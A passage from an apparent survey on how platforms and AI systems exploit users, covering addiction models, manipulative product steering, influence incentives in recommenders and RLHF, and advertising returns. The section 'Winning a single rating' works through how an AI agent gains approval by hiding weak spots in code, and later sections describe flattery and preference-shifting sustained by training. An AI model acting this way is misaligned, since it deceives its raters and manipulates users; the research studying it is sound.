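If platform A adds one unit of addictiveness, it takes half an hour of the user's time from platform B. If B does the same, the split returns to two hours each. Neither platform has gained time, and the user has lost more than a quarter of her satisfaction. Each platform could still gain time by adding a little more addictiveness. They stop at about 1.38 units each, where she would be just as well off leaving one platform and spending all four hours on the other.

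If A were the only platform, it would already have her four hours, so it would have no reason to add addictiveness. Her satisfaction would be 0.98, slightly more than she gets from two competing platforms. A single owner of both platforms would also leave addictiveness at zero, since it gains nothing when she moves from one to the other. Her satisfaction would then be the full 1.73. This assumes that an owner who earns the same either way chooses what is better for the user. Ichihashi and Kim show that the assumption is unnecessary if addictive features cost even a little to build.

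### When competition helps

Competition does harm here because the user's time is already full, so a platform can gain minutes only by taking them from a rival. When she has time to spare, even a platform without rivals has a reason to be addictive. If each hour online now takes away 0.5 in satisfaction from other activities, she would leave a single platform with no addictiveness after about 42 minutes and be 0.15 better off than if she had not joined. The platform can keep her for a full hour by raising d to 0.31, but she then gains nothing from joining.

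A second platform can help her if each extra hour means giving up something more valuable than the last, as when people cut into work and then into sleep. Time on one platform then makes joining the other less attractive, so both have to offer her more. If what she gives up is worth the same every hour, as in the example, she decides about each platform separately, and each treats her as a monopolist would.

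The result changes again if addictive features are expensive. Ichihashi and Kim find that above a certain cost, competing platforms are more addictive than jointly run ones, however much time the user has. The competing platforms would all earn more if they agreed to limit what they spend on addictiveness, much as firms can waste money on advertising campaigns that cancel each other out. If a feature makes the service both better and harder to leave, competition improves quality. The harmful results all depend on the assumption that a platform has to give up quality to get more of the user's time.

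### Usage caps and subscriptions

Some governments have limited how long people can use such services. In 2003, Thailand barred young people from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In the model, a cap can help even a user who would have stayed within it, because it changes what platforms gain from being addictive. If a regulator limits the user with one platform to 42 minutes, the platform gains nothing by being addictive, and she keeps the whole 0.15.

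With two platforms and the same cost of time, a one-hour limit on her total use would lower addictiveness from 0.31 to about 0.16 and raise her gain from zero to 0.07. No limit on total time can eliminate addictiveness, because the platforms would still compete for shares of that time, but a separate 42-minute limit on each platform would. People can't get this benefit by limiting their own use, because no platform redesigns its service for one user.

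A cap can also make the user worse off. In the four-hour example, where she has no better use for her time, a three-hour limit would reduce addictiveness from 1.38 to 0.93 but also reduce her satisfaction from 0.93 to 0.87. Ichihashi and Kim prove that some cap helps when she would otherwise have time left over.

A platform that charges a fixed price and shows no advertisements earns nothing from extra minutes, and people will pay more to join a better service, so it sets addictiveness to zero. But the user can be worse off than with free, addictive platforms. With four hours and two subscription platforms, her satisfaction before paying is 1.73, but each platform can charge her the equivalent of 0.75. That leaves her with 0.23, compared with 0.93 when both are free.

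Each subscription platform can charge as much as she would lose by dropping it. With no addictiveness, two more hours on the other platform would add only 0.12, so she would lose a lot by dropping one, and the price is high. On the free platforms, where d is 1.38, two more hours on the other would add 0.46. She can therefore more easily threaten to leave, which limits how bad the platforms can make their service. When her total time is fixed and she gives up nothing by spending it on the platforms, this result always holds with two or more platforms. A single subscription platform would charge her the full value of the benefit she gets from it.

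The protection depends on users who know that the service will draw them in and who stay away if it isn't worth it. The service doesn't risk losing people who join without expecting this. The model also leaves out renewals. Real subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, so a subscription service can also profit from a habit, even if its revenue doesn't depend on how many minutes they spend.

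### Products that look better than they are

A platform can also profit from knowing which products will mislead people. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time, and she slowly learns whether it is any good. Some bad products have "glossiness", such as attractive packaging or hidden costs, which delays her discovery that they are bad. The platform can tell which products these are from its data on similar customers, but she doesn't realise that it can.

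Their working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), gives the details. In a simple example, a good product is worth $10 a month to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. A user who buys a bad product without gloss finds out after a month on average, while one who buys a glossy bad product notices nothing until the gloss fades. The platform charges what the user expects the product to be worth, which is $5 at first. Each month that she finds nothing wrong makes her more confident that the product is good, so the platform raises the price.

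Before the platform has the data, it knows no more than she does, and on average she gets what she pays for. Once it has the data, it knows that any glossy product is bad and that any other product has a two-thirds chance of being good. She then pays $5 for a product worth $6.67 on average if the platform steers her away from the glossy ones, or for a worthless product if it steers her towards them.

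The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it lasts for years, she will still be buying the glossy product after three months, at about $6.56, whereas a product without gloss has a 32 per cent chance of having disappointed her by then. The platform therefore earns more from the product it knows to be bad. If the gloss fades in a few days, she will soon discover that the product is bad, so the platform earns more from one that will probably keep her satisfied. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data make users better off when gloss fades fast enough and worse off when it lasts long enough. The data raise the platform's profit in both cases.

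A larger range of products can make this worse. In the example, a quarter of all products are bad and glossy. The chance that at least one product is glossy is 44 per cent with two products and 94 per cent with ten. With more products, the platform is more likely to find a glossy one that seems to the user almost as promising as the others. The researchers prove that adding products harms users under these conditions if the gloss lasts and the user starts with no strong opinions.

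The platform's advantage depends heavily on the user drawing no conclusions from what it offers. If she treated as a warning any offer other than the product she already thought best, the platform could not use its knowledge against her. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether people will learn to do this, and they don't study competing platforms.

### Why more engagement can mean less satisfaction

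Even a platform that only wants to please its users can leave them worse off, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues with its impulsive and deliberate sides. To work out the user's satisfaction, keep p and q as before, and let v be what an item is worth to her deliberate side while she still wants more, and W what she could get from doing something else in the same time. Her average satisfaction from a visit is

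(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part is what she gains until she has had enough, and the second is the time she loses after that. In the table, q is 0.9 and W is 1. In the third column, every item is worth 2. In the last column, content that is harder to stop watching is also better, so an item is worth 2 + p.

| p | Items per visit | Satisfaction if v = 2 | Satisfaction if v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
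| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.68 | 12 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 29 | below zero, so she stays away | 0.5 |

When better content is also harder to stop watching, a moderate p is best for her, and a platform that lengthens sessions from 10 items to 12 makes her better off. If the platform keeps using session length as its guide, it will raise p past the level that is best for her, and nothing in the data will show it. In both columns, the content that holds her longest leaves her with no satisfaction. With v = 2, sessions grow to 20 items and then she quits, which a platform that took longer sessions as proof of happier users would not expect.

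Sessions can also grow because the content is less useful. Suppose someone wants to know how to pair a set of earphones, and the time each video takes is worth 1 to her. If she watches one clear video worth 11 and leaves, her satisfaction is 10. If the platform instead shows her vaguer videos worth 2 each, and she still wants more after each with probability 0.8, she watches five on average and her average total satisfaction is 5. She watches none of them on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the most satisfying, it is either harder to stop watching than the most satisfying content, or worth less per item and slower to satisfy her.

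If no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable, engagement is a good guide. To look for evidence of whether this is the case, a platform can survey users and check whether satisfaction falls after long sessions, or measure how many people visit as well as how long they stay. It can also insert breaks. A break makes little difference to someone who wants to continue, so if many people leave at one, they were probably watching against their better judgement.

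### What it costs to steer the algorithm

Users can try to correct the algorithm by refusing some of what it offers, as in the music app whose user wants calm tracks while she works. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how far ahead such a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. Say a calm track is worth 10 to her and a distracting one 8. If she refuses a distracting track, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on every later track, once the algorithm has learned from her refusal. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 tracks ahead. If a distracting track is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 tracks ahead. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she accepts everything, and the algorithm keeps playing whatever keeps her listening longest.

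She faces this problem when most other users like the distracting music, so the algorithm predicts that she does too. If enough people share her wishes, she may need to refuse only occasionally or not at all.

A small button for showing disinterest makes it easier for a listener to steer the algorithm, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose each press lowers her payoff by 1, and distracting music keeps people listening twice as long as calm music. She can then accept almost half of the distracting tracks and use the button to make her wishes clear. The number of tracks she has to look ahead falls from 5 to 3.5, or from 20 to 12.5 in the harder case, because she gives up less music to signal what she wants. These numbers are probably too favourable, since the model assumes that users know exactly what each track is worth to them and that the algorithm understands their strategies.

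The same calculation applies to a chatbot whose owner charges for each use. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer may want one quick answer. A therapy chatbot may keep a client talking for weeks by affirming what he says, even if this delays his progress. If he values the comfort of being affirmed almost as much as the progress, refusing it makes sense only if he looks far into the future.

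### Changed wants and fixed weaknesses

In the models of impulsive users and of steering, the user does not change. The content appeals to a weakness she already had, and if the platform replaced it, she would behave as if she had never seen it. In the model of glossy products, her tastes also stay fixed, but the platform changes her beliefs by choosing what she gets to try, and she stays mistaken until she receives bad news.

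Habit models are the only ones here in which use today changes what a person wants later. Becker and Murphy would still call the person's preferences stable, because the formula linking his stock of past use to his enjoyment never changes. This is mostly a difference in wording, since a seller who builds up that stock changes what the customer will buy next year. That counts as reshaping his preferences, just as giving him a new taste through advertising does.

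Addictive platforms can belong to either group. Ichihashi and Kim show that their equations fit a habit, where early use raises the time a person later needs to feel satisfied. The equations also fit a platform that requires new users to share personal data, which they dislike doing, and then uses the data to make the service more absorbing. Only the habit changes the user, but competition and caps have the same effects in both cases.

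Exploiting a fixed weakness benefits a platform sooner than building a habit does. The platform gets extra minutes in the same session and only has to choose different content, so an optimiser that counts nothing beyond today will do it. Building a habit often requires a sacrifice first, and is worthwhile only to an optimiser that counts later sales and predicts it will get them. Taking later use into account can also lead a platform to hold back. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) describes a simulator of addicted video users, built mainly to help reduce addiction. The paper reports that similar videos tire people out, and suggests that platforms could also use the simulator to schedule content so that users keep coming back without burning out.

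## Theory: AI systems that influence the people who rate them

A company that sells to beginners at a loss does so because someone there expects later sales. An AI system, by contrast, can learn to change people without anyone planning it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward. A system has an *influence incentive* when changing the person who supplies its reward would raise that reward. This requires that the system's action changes the person, that the changed person determines the reward, and that training credits that reward to the action. If any of these conditions is missing, people may still change, but training does not systematically favour changing them.

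### From a post to a click

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw such situations as *causal influence diagrams*. Each diagram has points for the system's decision, its reward and whatever lies between them, with arrows from causes to effects. When a recommender chooses a post, one arrow runs from that choice directly to the user's clicks, since some posts interest her more than others. Another runs from the choice to her opinions, and a third from her opinions to her clicks.

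The paper proves that influencing a user's opinions can be a means of earning reward, which it calls an *instrumental control incentive*, exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the opinions to the reward. Suppose a user clicks on 45 per cent of apolitical posts and 40 per cent of political ones. After a week of political posts her opinions harden, and she clicks on 50 per cent of political posts. Political posts therefore earn more reward than apolitical ones if her opinions can change, but not if they are held fixed.

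If the company gave the system the same reward for every post, political posts would harden the user's opinions just as much, but training would not favour them for it, because hardened opinions would not raise the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses the same link to reward in its definition of intention, where an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it get its reward.

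A diagram shows that an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is or whether the system would gain more by serving the user. Everitt and colleagues make this point. The diagram would have the same arrows for an encyclopaedia whose articles make readers more curious.

They also suggest fixing this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. In the example, that model would predict a 40 per cent click rate for political posts however much the feed had since changed her, so the apolitical posts would earn more reward. But the model has to predict what she would have clicked on before the feed influenced her. If its data come from people who had already scrolled through a week of posts, its predictions will reflect the effect of those posts. Training it on posts that users saw one at a time would help.

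### Learning and steering

Economists met a version of this problem in forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so defeats itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose a candidate would get 40 per cent of the vote if the forecast were zero, and every ten points of forecast support add two points to the result. A forecast of 50 per cent then comes true, but ten of those points are due to the forecast itself. A recommender's predictions may likewise be accurate because the recommender made them come true.

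*Performative prediction* is the study of models that change what they predict. Its central equation splits a new model's error into two parts:

error after release = error on people as they are now + (error on people as the model makes them − error on people as they are now).

A system can reduce the first part by *learning*, which means predicting the same people better. It can reduce the second by *steering*, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose a user picks politics 60 per cent of the time and the model always predicts politics, so it is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Better data about her evenings and weekends might reduce that to 30 per cent. If the model instead fills her feed with politics until she picks it 80 per cent of the time, its error rate falls to 20 per cent, although it has learned nothing about her.

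Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, match learning and steering to ordinary engineering practice. Training on past data is learning. A company that runs A/B tests shows different versions to different users and keeps the one with the better results. Those results also reflect how each version affected its users, so the company can select for steering even if nobody designed the system to steer.

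The gain from steering depends on *performative power*, the average change in people's data that a firm can cause by its choice of model. When this power is low, a firm can hardly do better by steering people than by learning about them as they are. In a market model of performative power, monopoly and personalisation raise it, and competition between two firms with identical services can bring it to zero. People in this model decide for themselves whether changing is worth the trouble, as video makers do when they rewrite their titles to rank higher, so the result tells us less about viewers whose tastes drift while they watch. It therefore need not contradict Ichihashi and Kim, in whose model the competing platforms were the addictive ones.

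The purpose of a prediction can also be to steer the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical risk score, which is most useful when it leads someone to prevent the illness it predicts.

### Winning a single rating

An AI agent rated on one piece of work can raise its rating without changing what anyone wants. Suppose it writes a program that is right with probability *p*. If the program is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability *d*, and he approves anything in which he finds no error. Then

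approval = 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.3, the rater approves 82 per cent of the work although only 40 per cent is right. Suppose the agent has an hour left. If it improves the program and raises *p* to 0.6, approval rises by 6 percentage points. If it instead writes a confident summary and tidies the code to hide the weak spots, cutting *d* to 0.1, approval rises by 12 points, twice as much.

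If the rater instead catches 90 per cent of errors, the same improvement in *p* adds 0.18, while an equal cut in *d*, from 0.9 to 0.7, adds 0.12, so honest work adds more. In general, a small rise in *p* adds *d* times its size, and a small cut in *d* adds (1 − *p*) times its size. For equal steps, honest work therefore adds more whenever *p* + *d* is more than 1.

An hour may raise *p* by a different amount than it could lower *d*. Honest work is then the better use of the hour if it raises *p* by more than (1 − *p*)/*d* times the amount by which the hour could have lowered *d*.

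| Chance the work is right (*p*) | Chance the rater catches an error (*d*) | Approval now | Ratio that honest work has to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.995 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 12 |

There are two opposite claims about what happens as agents become more capable. One is that good work becomes easier for them, so they have less reason to mislead anyone. The formula supports this for a fixed task. When *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and the rater stays the same, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.33, and the most that presentation can add falls from 0.18 to 0.03.

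The other claim is that stronger agents also persuade better, especially on work that people cannot check. The formula supports this too, because people give stronger agents harder jobs. If raters catch only one error in twenty, an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has the same ratio as the weak agent in the second row, and on a job hard enough to lower *p* back to 0.4, the ratio is 12.

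In that last row, though, the agent already gets approval 97 per cent of the time for work that is mostly wrong. It can gain little more approval by persuading raters and almost none by improving its work, so I expect carelessness there as much as trickery.

If greater capability doubles what an agent can achieve in an hour of either work or persuasion, its choice between them does not change. So the formula doesn't favour either claim in general, and which one holds depends on whether checking keeps up with the work. When a computer checks a mathematical proof, *d* is close to 1 and no summary can lower it, so even a very persuasive agent does better by getting the proof right.

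Harsher penalties for bad work don't remove the advantage of misleading presentation. If the agent loses a point for a rejection as well as missing out on the approval, both gains double, to 0.12 and 0.24, and presentation still earns twice as much. Penalizing the misleading presentation itself would change the comparison, but someone would have to detect it first.

The formula also assumes that raters never reject correct work. If they reject a share *f* of it, a rise in *p* increases approval by only *d* − *f* times its size. With *f* = 0.1, the hour of honest work in the first example adds 0.04 instead of 0.06. When *f* equals *d*, the rating carries no information about correctness, and improving the work does not increase approval. Some presentation is honest, such as a clear explanation that lowers *f* by helping the rater recognise a right answer.

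In practice, training can lead an AI system to influence its raters when that is easier than serving them better. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF raised performance as perceived by human evaluators by 9.4 points, while true correctness fell by 1.8.

### When lasting change pays

Like building a habit, changing what a rater wants usually brings rewards later, so it is worthwhile only if training counts later rewards from the same person.

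Carroll and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 paper with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He values the first one the system shows him at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. Showing him nothing has a value of zero. Showing him a conspiracy theory at every step therefore totals −100 over one step, zero over two, and more than zero over three or more. If training gives each step a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before, the long-run total is positive when that fraction exceeds one half.

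They prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot go back after a change. If the system would get a higher average reward from the changed person than the best it could achieve without changing him, then influencing him is optimal over a long enough horizon. The system gives up reward only while it is changing him, and the higher reward afterwards eventually outweighs that loss.

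A short horizon therefore removes some kinds of influence but can encourage others, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will take the lost clicks into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also allows influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult subject or gradually weakening a resolution, so no single horizon rules out every bad kind of influence.

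Training methods differ in how far they meet the condition.

| Training set-up | Does training count later rewards from the same person? |
|---|---|
| Recommender trained on long-run engagement | Yes, directly |
| Recommender trained only on the next click | No, unless the company picks versions by their later results |
| RLHF with contractors who compare single answers | No |
| Training over long conversations with a fixed reward model | It counts later turns, but the fixed model's standards don't move with the user |
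| Repeated retraining on returning users' feedback | Yes, indirectly, from one round to the next |
| A personal model that keeps learning from one user | Yes, if later feedback decides which of its habits survive |

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes the last of these. It argues that models should learn continually from each user's ratings, corrections and behaviour, because a model trained on averages suits nobody well. It accepts that this risks psychological manipulation and locking in a user's present values, but argues that limits on personalisation can contain these risks.

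### Incentives that training hides and reveals

The indirect route in the table is easy to overlook. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes an incentive that exists from one that a learner can find. A recommender trained on the next click could score better by changing its users, but the incentive is hidden because training never connects the change with the better score. A different training method can reveal the incentive, even though the measure of success stays the same.

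Their simplest test is a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that counts only the current step should never cooperate. Cooperation is a failure in this test because it represents giving up reward now to cause a change that brings more later. Ordinary learning algorithms passed almost every time.

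Krueger and his co-authors then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a learner at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still looked only one step ahead, but selection favoured agents that had earlier set up good conditions for themselves.

Agents could fail without looking ahead. Some failed even when selection happened after every step. The Q-learning algorithm also failed with no selection at all, continuing to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation and high rewards tend to occur together, and the agent attributes the rewards to cooperating.

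Retraining a chatbot on its regular users' ratings could work the same way. Suppose new users approve of 60 per cent of plain answers and 50 per cent of flattering ones, but a month of flattery raises the second figure to 70. A developer who tests on new users will keep the plain style, while one who retrains on regular users of a flattering version will find that they prefer flattery and will strengthen it. The chatbot would first have to flatter people for some other reason, such as a quirk of its earlier training, but after that the changed users' ratings would sustain the flattery.

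Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that, under certain conditions, such retraining settles at a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data it produces. They compare this to an echo chamber. The data then contain no sign that a different model, with different users, would do better.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topic it shows them, and more loyal if they like it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests further and changed the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so in this simulation only the stronger learners exploited the incentive. The researchers built the shifts into the simulation, so the results show how a training method can increase them, but not how large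 they would be on a real platform.

They tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes another simulation in which a recommender learned directly to exploit the incentive. Its early recommendations polarised users, and its later ones then succeeded more consistently by catering to that polarisation.

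### Measuring the shift and charging for it

If a company can predict how a recommender will change its users' preferences, it can check for unwanted changes before release and train the recommender to avoid them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with records that platforms already have. A model is trained on past recommendations and choices to infer each user's preferences and how they change, then used to simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

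Deciding which shifts are bad is harder, so they compare against two sets of preferences that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and those she would have developed if the recommender had chosen at random. They call the changes in the second case *natural preference shifts*. Alongside engagement, they add to the training objective how much she would have valued the chosen items under each set of preferences.

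They tested this on simulated users who gradually come to prefer what they expect to see, and whose choices are easier to predict when they have some preferences than when they have others. The table gives average totals for three recommenders.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
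| Looks far ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes into one small region. It got the most engagement, with items those users would at first have valued at almost nothing. The added terms prevented most of this, but they cut engagement by 30 per cent, which the paper calls slight. The company would then earn less than it would with the short-sighted recommender. A company paid by engagement would need some other reason to use the added terms.

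The learned model ranked the recommenders correctly, although it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score as 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. The users were simulated, and the researchers had chosen the setting so that a far-sighted system would manipulate them. Field experiments are needed to find out whether real feeds change people this much.

The reference point also has to be good for the person. Someone who would have drifted into despair with a random feed gains little from a system that keeps her close to that path. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes capping both the total shift a system may cause over a given period and the shift at each step, relative to a baseline system, but someone still has to choose the caps and the baseline.

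### Which preferences should count

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask whether a better objective could avoid these choices. They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose preferences they use to evaluate each action. Besides Bob, their examples include Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate living as a poet.

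| Objective | Preferences that judge each action | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that moment | Favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Initial | Those he had at the start | Can lock him into them, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping him do better than that, and can still make Derek a poet |
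| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set he could come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

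Recommenders that maximise long-run engagement come closest to the real-time objective. Standard RLHF resembles the final objective, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, or the myopic one, because each answer counts separately. Under the final objective, the system can gain from influencing Bob even in a single step, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when he judges the result.

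Judging by people's initial preferences can keep them from changing those preferences, although it sounds safer. A therapy chatbot trained on what its client Charlie approves of today may encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought, even if he was about to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have strengthened the preference he reports.

The last objective in the table, which is the most cautious, allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. No action qualifies in Bob's case, because one version of him wants the videos and the other doesn't.

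If Bob's numbers stayed the same but the conspiracy videos were replaced with piano lessons, which he hates at first and comes to love, most people would then want the system to go ahead. So no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires a judgement about which kinds of change are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definitive standard exists. They are still cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

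Records of people's choices won't supply the missing judgement either, because a person who has thought again and one worn down by a chatbot can give the same answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of changing moral preferences, finds that methods which learn from choices alone are poor at identifying how and why someone's preferences changed.

### Taking the person out of the calculation

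A developer who cannot say which preferences are best can still try to ensure that the system is not rewarded for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, show how to train a system only on the effects that do not pass through a protected part of the world. They call that part *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their main example is a user's preferences.

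They illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short way. The path-specific method scores each action as though the man were still in the way, so pushing him gains nothing and the robot takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot uses the short way. It has no incentive to keep him where he is, and a recommender trained like this would likewise have no incentive to stop users changing their minds.

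For the user who clicks on 40 per cent of political posts and 45 per cent of apolitical ones, the method would hold her opinions fixed and choose the apolitical posts. The separate click model that Everitt and colleagues suggest is a special case of this method.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran the method in the news simulation that Krueger and his co-authors had built. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The drift continued because users in that simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, and an accurate recommender changes them more because it keeps showing the same topics. Removing the incentive is enough only if side effects are mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and admit is hard to prove.

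The method has other drawbacks. The developer needs a causal diagram of the situation and some way of observing preferences or beliefs. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects that the method requires, so the developer also has to build a simulation and trust it. Someone also has to make the moral judgment of what counts as delicate.

The same idea would change the choice for the agent with an hour left. If the developer scores the agent's work as though the rater still caught 30 per cent of errors, presentation adds nothing and honest work adds 0.06. The developer could do this roughly by using a second rater who sees the program without the agent's summary. But that rater would also miss the benefit of an honest explanation, and if neither rater can tell whether the program works, the developer still can't find out from the score.

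## Sales data: how much demand advertising creates

In the worked example, more advertising pays only if the advertising elasticity is above 0.25. Most television advertising has a much lower elasticity. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated it for 288 established brands sold in American shops, including Gatorade and Chobani yoghurt. The median was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

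### Television advertising for 288 brands

The researchers combined weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of which advertisements ran in each local market and roughly how many households saw them. Firms advertise most where and when people already want the product, so simply comparing sales with advertising would be misleading. If an ice-cream maker advertises in July, its sales and advertising rise together even if nobody pays attention to the advertisements. The simple comparison gives a median elasticity of 0.030. This falls to 0.022 when the researchers compare each store only with itself, to 0.015 when they also allow for the time of year, and to 0.014 when they add national changes from month to month.

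The remaining differences in advertising come largely from how firms buy television time. They buy as much as 80 per cent of it well in advance, often in bulk, and the rest may be cheap in one city and unavailable in another. People in one city can therefore see more advertisements for a brand in a given week for reasons that have little to do with local demand for it.

As a check, the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets. A firm can buy local advertising only for a whole market, typically a city and the counties around it, so two neighbouring counties in different markets may have similar shoppers but see different amounts of advertising. If sales in one county rise relative to the other when its market gets more advertising, the advertising is probably the cause. This works only if demand in the two counties would otherwise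 have moved in parallel and few people cross the border to shop. The comparison gave a median of 0.0136 and a mean of 0.026, almost the same as the main estimates.

These elasticities include later sales, and the main estimates assume that an advertisement keeps 90% of its effect from one week to the next, for up to a year. Reviews of earlier published studies had put the average elasticity above 0.15, perhaps partly because large effects are easier to publish. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied advertising between cable households found an average of 0.05 for established products.

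In the worked example, spending another $10,000 on advertising sells 140 more units and earns $560 if the elasticity is 0.014, and earns $920 if it is 0.023. Counting customers who stay for years lowered the break-even elasticity to 0.07 in the most favourable case, still five times the median. Spending the $10,000 on better ingredients would lose less money than advertising even if it sold only 144 more units. If the ingredients don't pay for themselves either, the firm should do neither and, by the Dorfman–Steiner rule, cut its advertising from 10 per cent of revenue to about 0.6 per cent.

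Real brands spend less on advertising than this firm does. The median brand spends 2.8 per cent of its sales revenue on television advertising. With that budget and the median elasticity, each extra dollar of sales costs $2 of advertising, and the manufacturer keeps only part of that dollar. Shapiro and colleagues didn't know the manufacturers' margins, so they calculated returns for a range of plausible margins.

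| Manufacturer's margin, as a share of the shop price | Median return on one week's advertising | Brands with a positive return | Median return on all advertising | Brands with a positive return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −92% | 8% | −72% | 24% |
| 30% | −88% | 12% | −57% | 34% |
| 40% | −84% | 17% | −43% | 40% |

A return of −88 per cent means that the brand gets back 12 cents of each dollar it spends on advertising. The weekly figures compare a normal week's advertising with none in that week, leaving all other weeks unchanged. By this measure, more than 80 per cent of brands would gain by advertising a little less. The figures for all advertising compare a brand's whole schedule with never advertising, and at a 30 per cent margin about a third of brands profit from the whole schedule. So a small increase in demand may be cheap to create even when a larger one is not.

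### Why firms keep paying

The theory assumes that a firm knows how customers will respond to its advertising. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large online experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. Even so, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, mainly because spending varies so much from person to person. The standard deviation of customers' spending was often ten times the average.

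Suppose a retailer's customers spend an average of $10 each during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100. The campaign costs 10 cents a person and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales, so it breaks even if the average customer spends 20 cents more. The retailer shows the advertisements to a million people and withholds them from another million. It can then measure the difference in average spending to within about 28 cents, so its estimate of the return has a margin of error of about 139 percentage points. A campaign that breaks even could therefore look like a large loss or a large profit. To cut the margin of error to 10 points, the retailer would need about 190 million people in each group.

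Firms that don't run experiments can easily overestimate how many sales their search advertisements create, because many people who click on one and then buy something were already looking for it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of experiments at eBay, which was paying search engines to show its advertisements beside their results. The measured returns were a fraction of what other methods had suggested. Advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because someone who types "eBay" was already going to the site. On other searches, the advertisements did win purchases from new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative.

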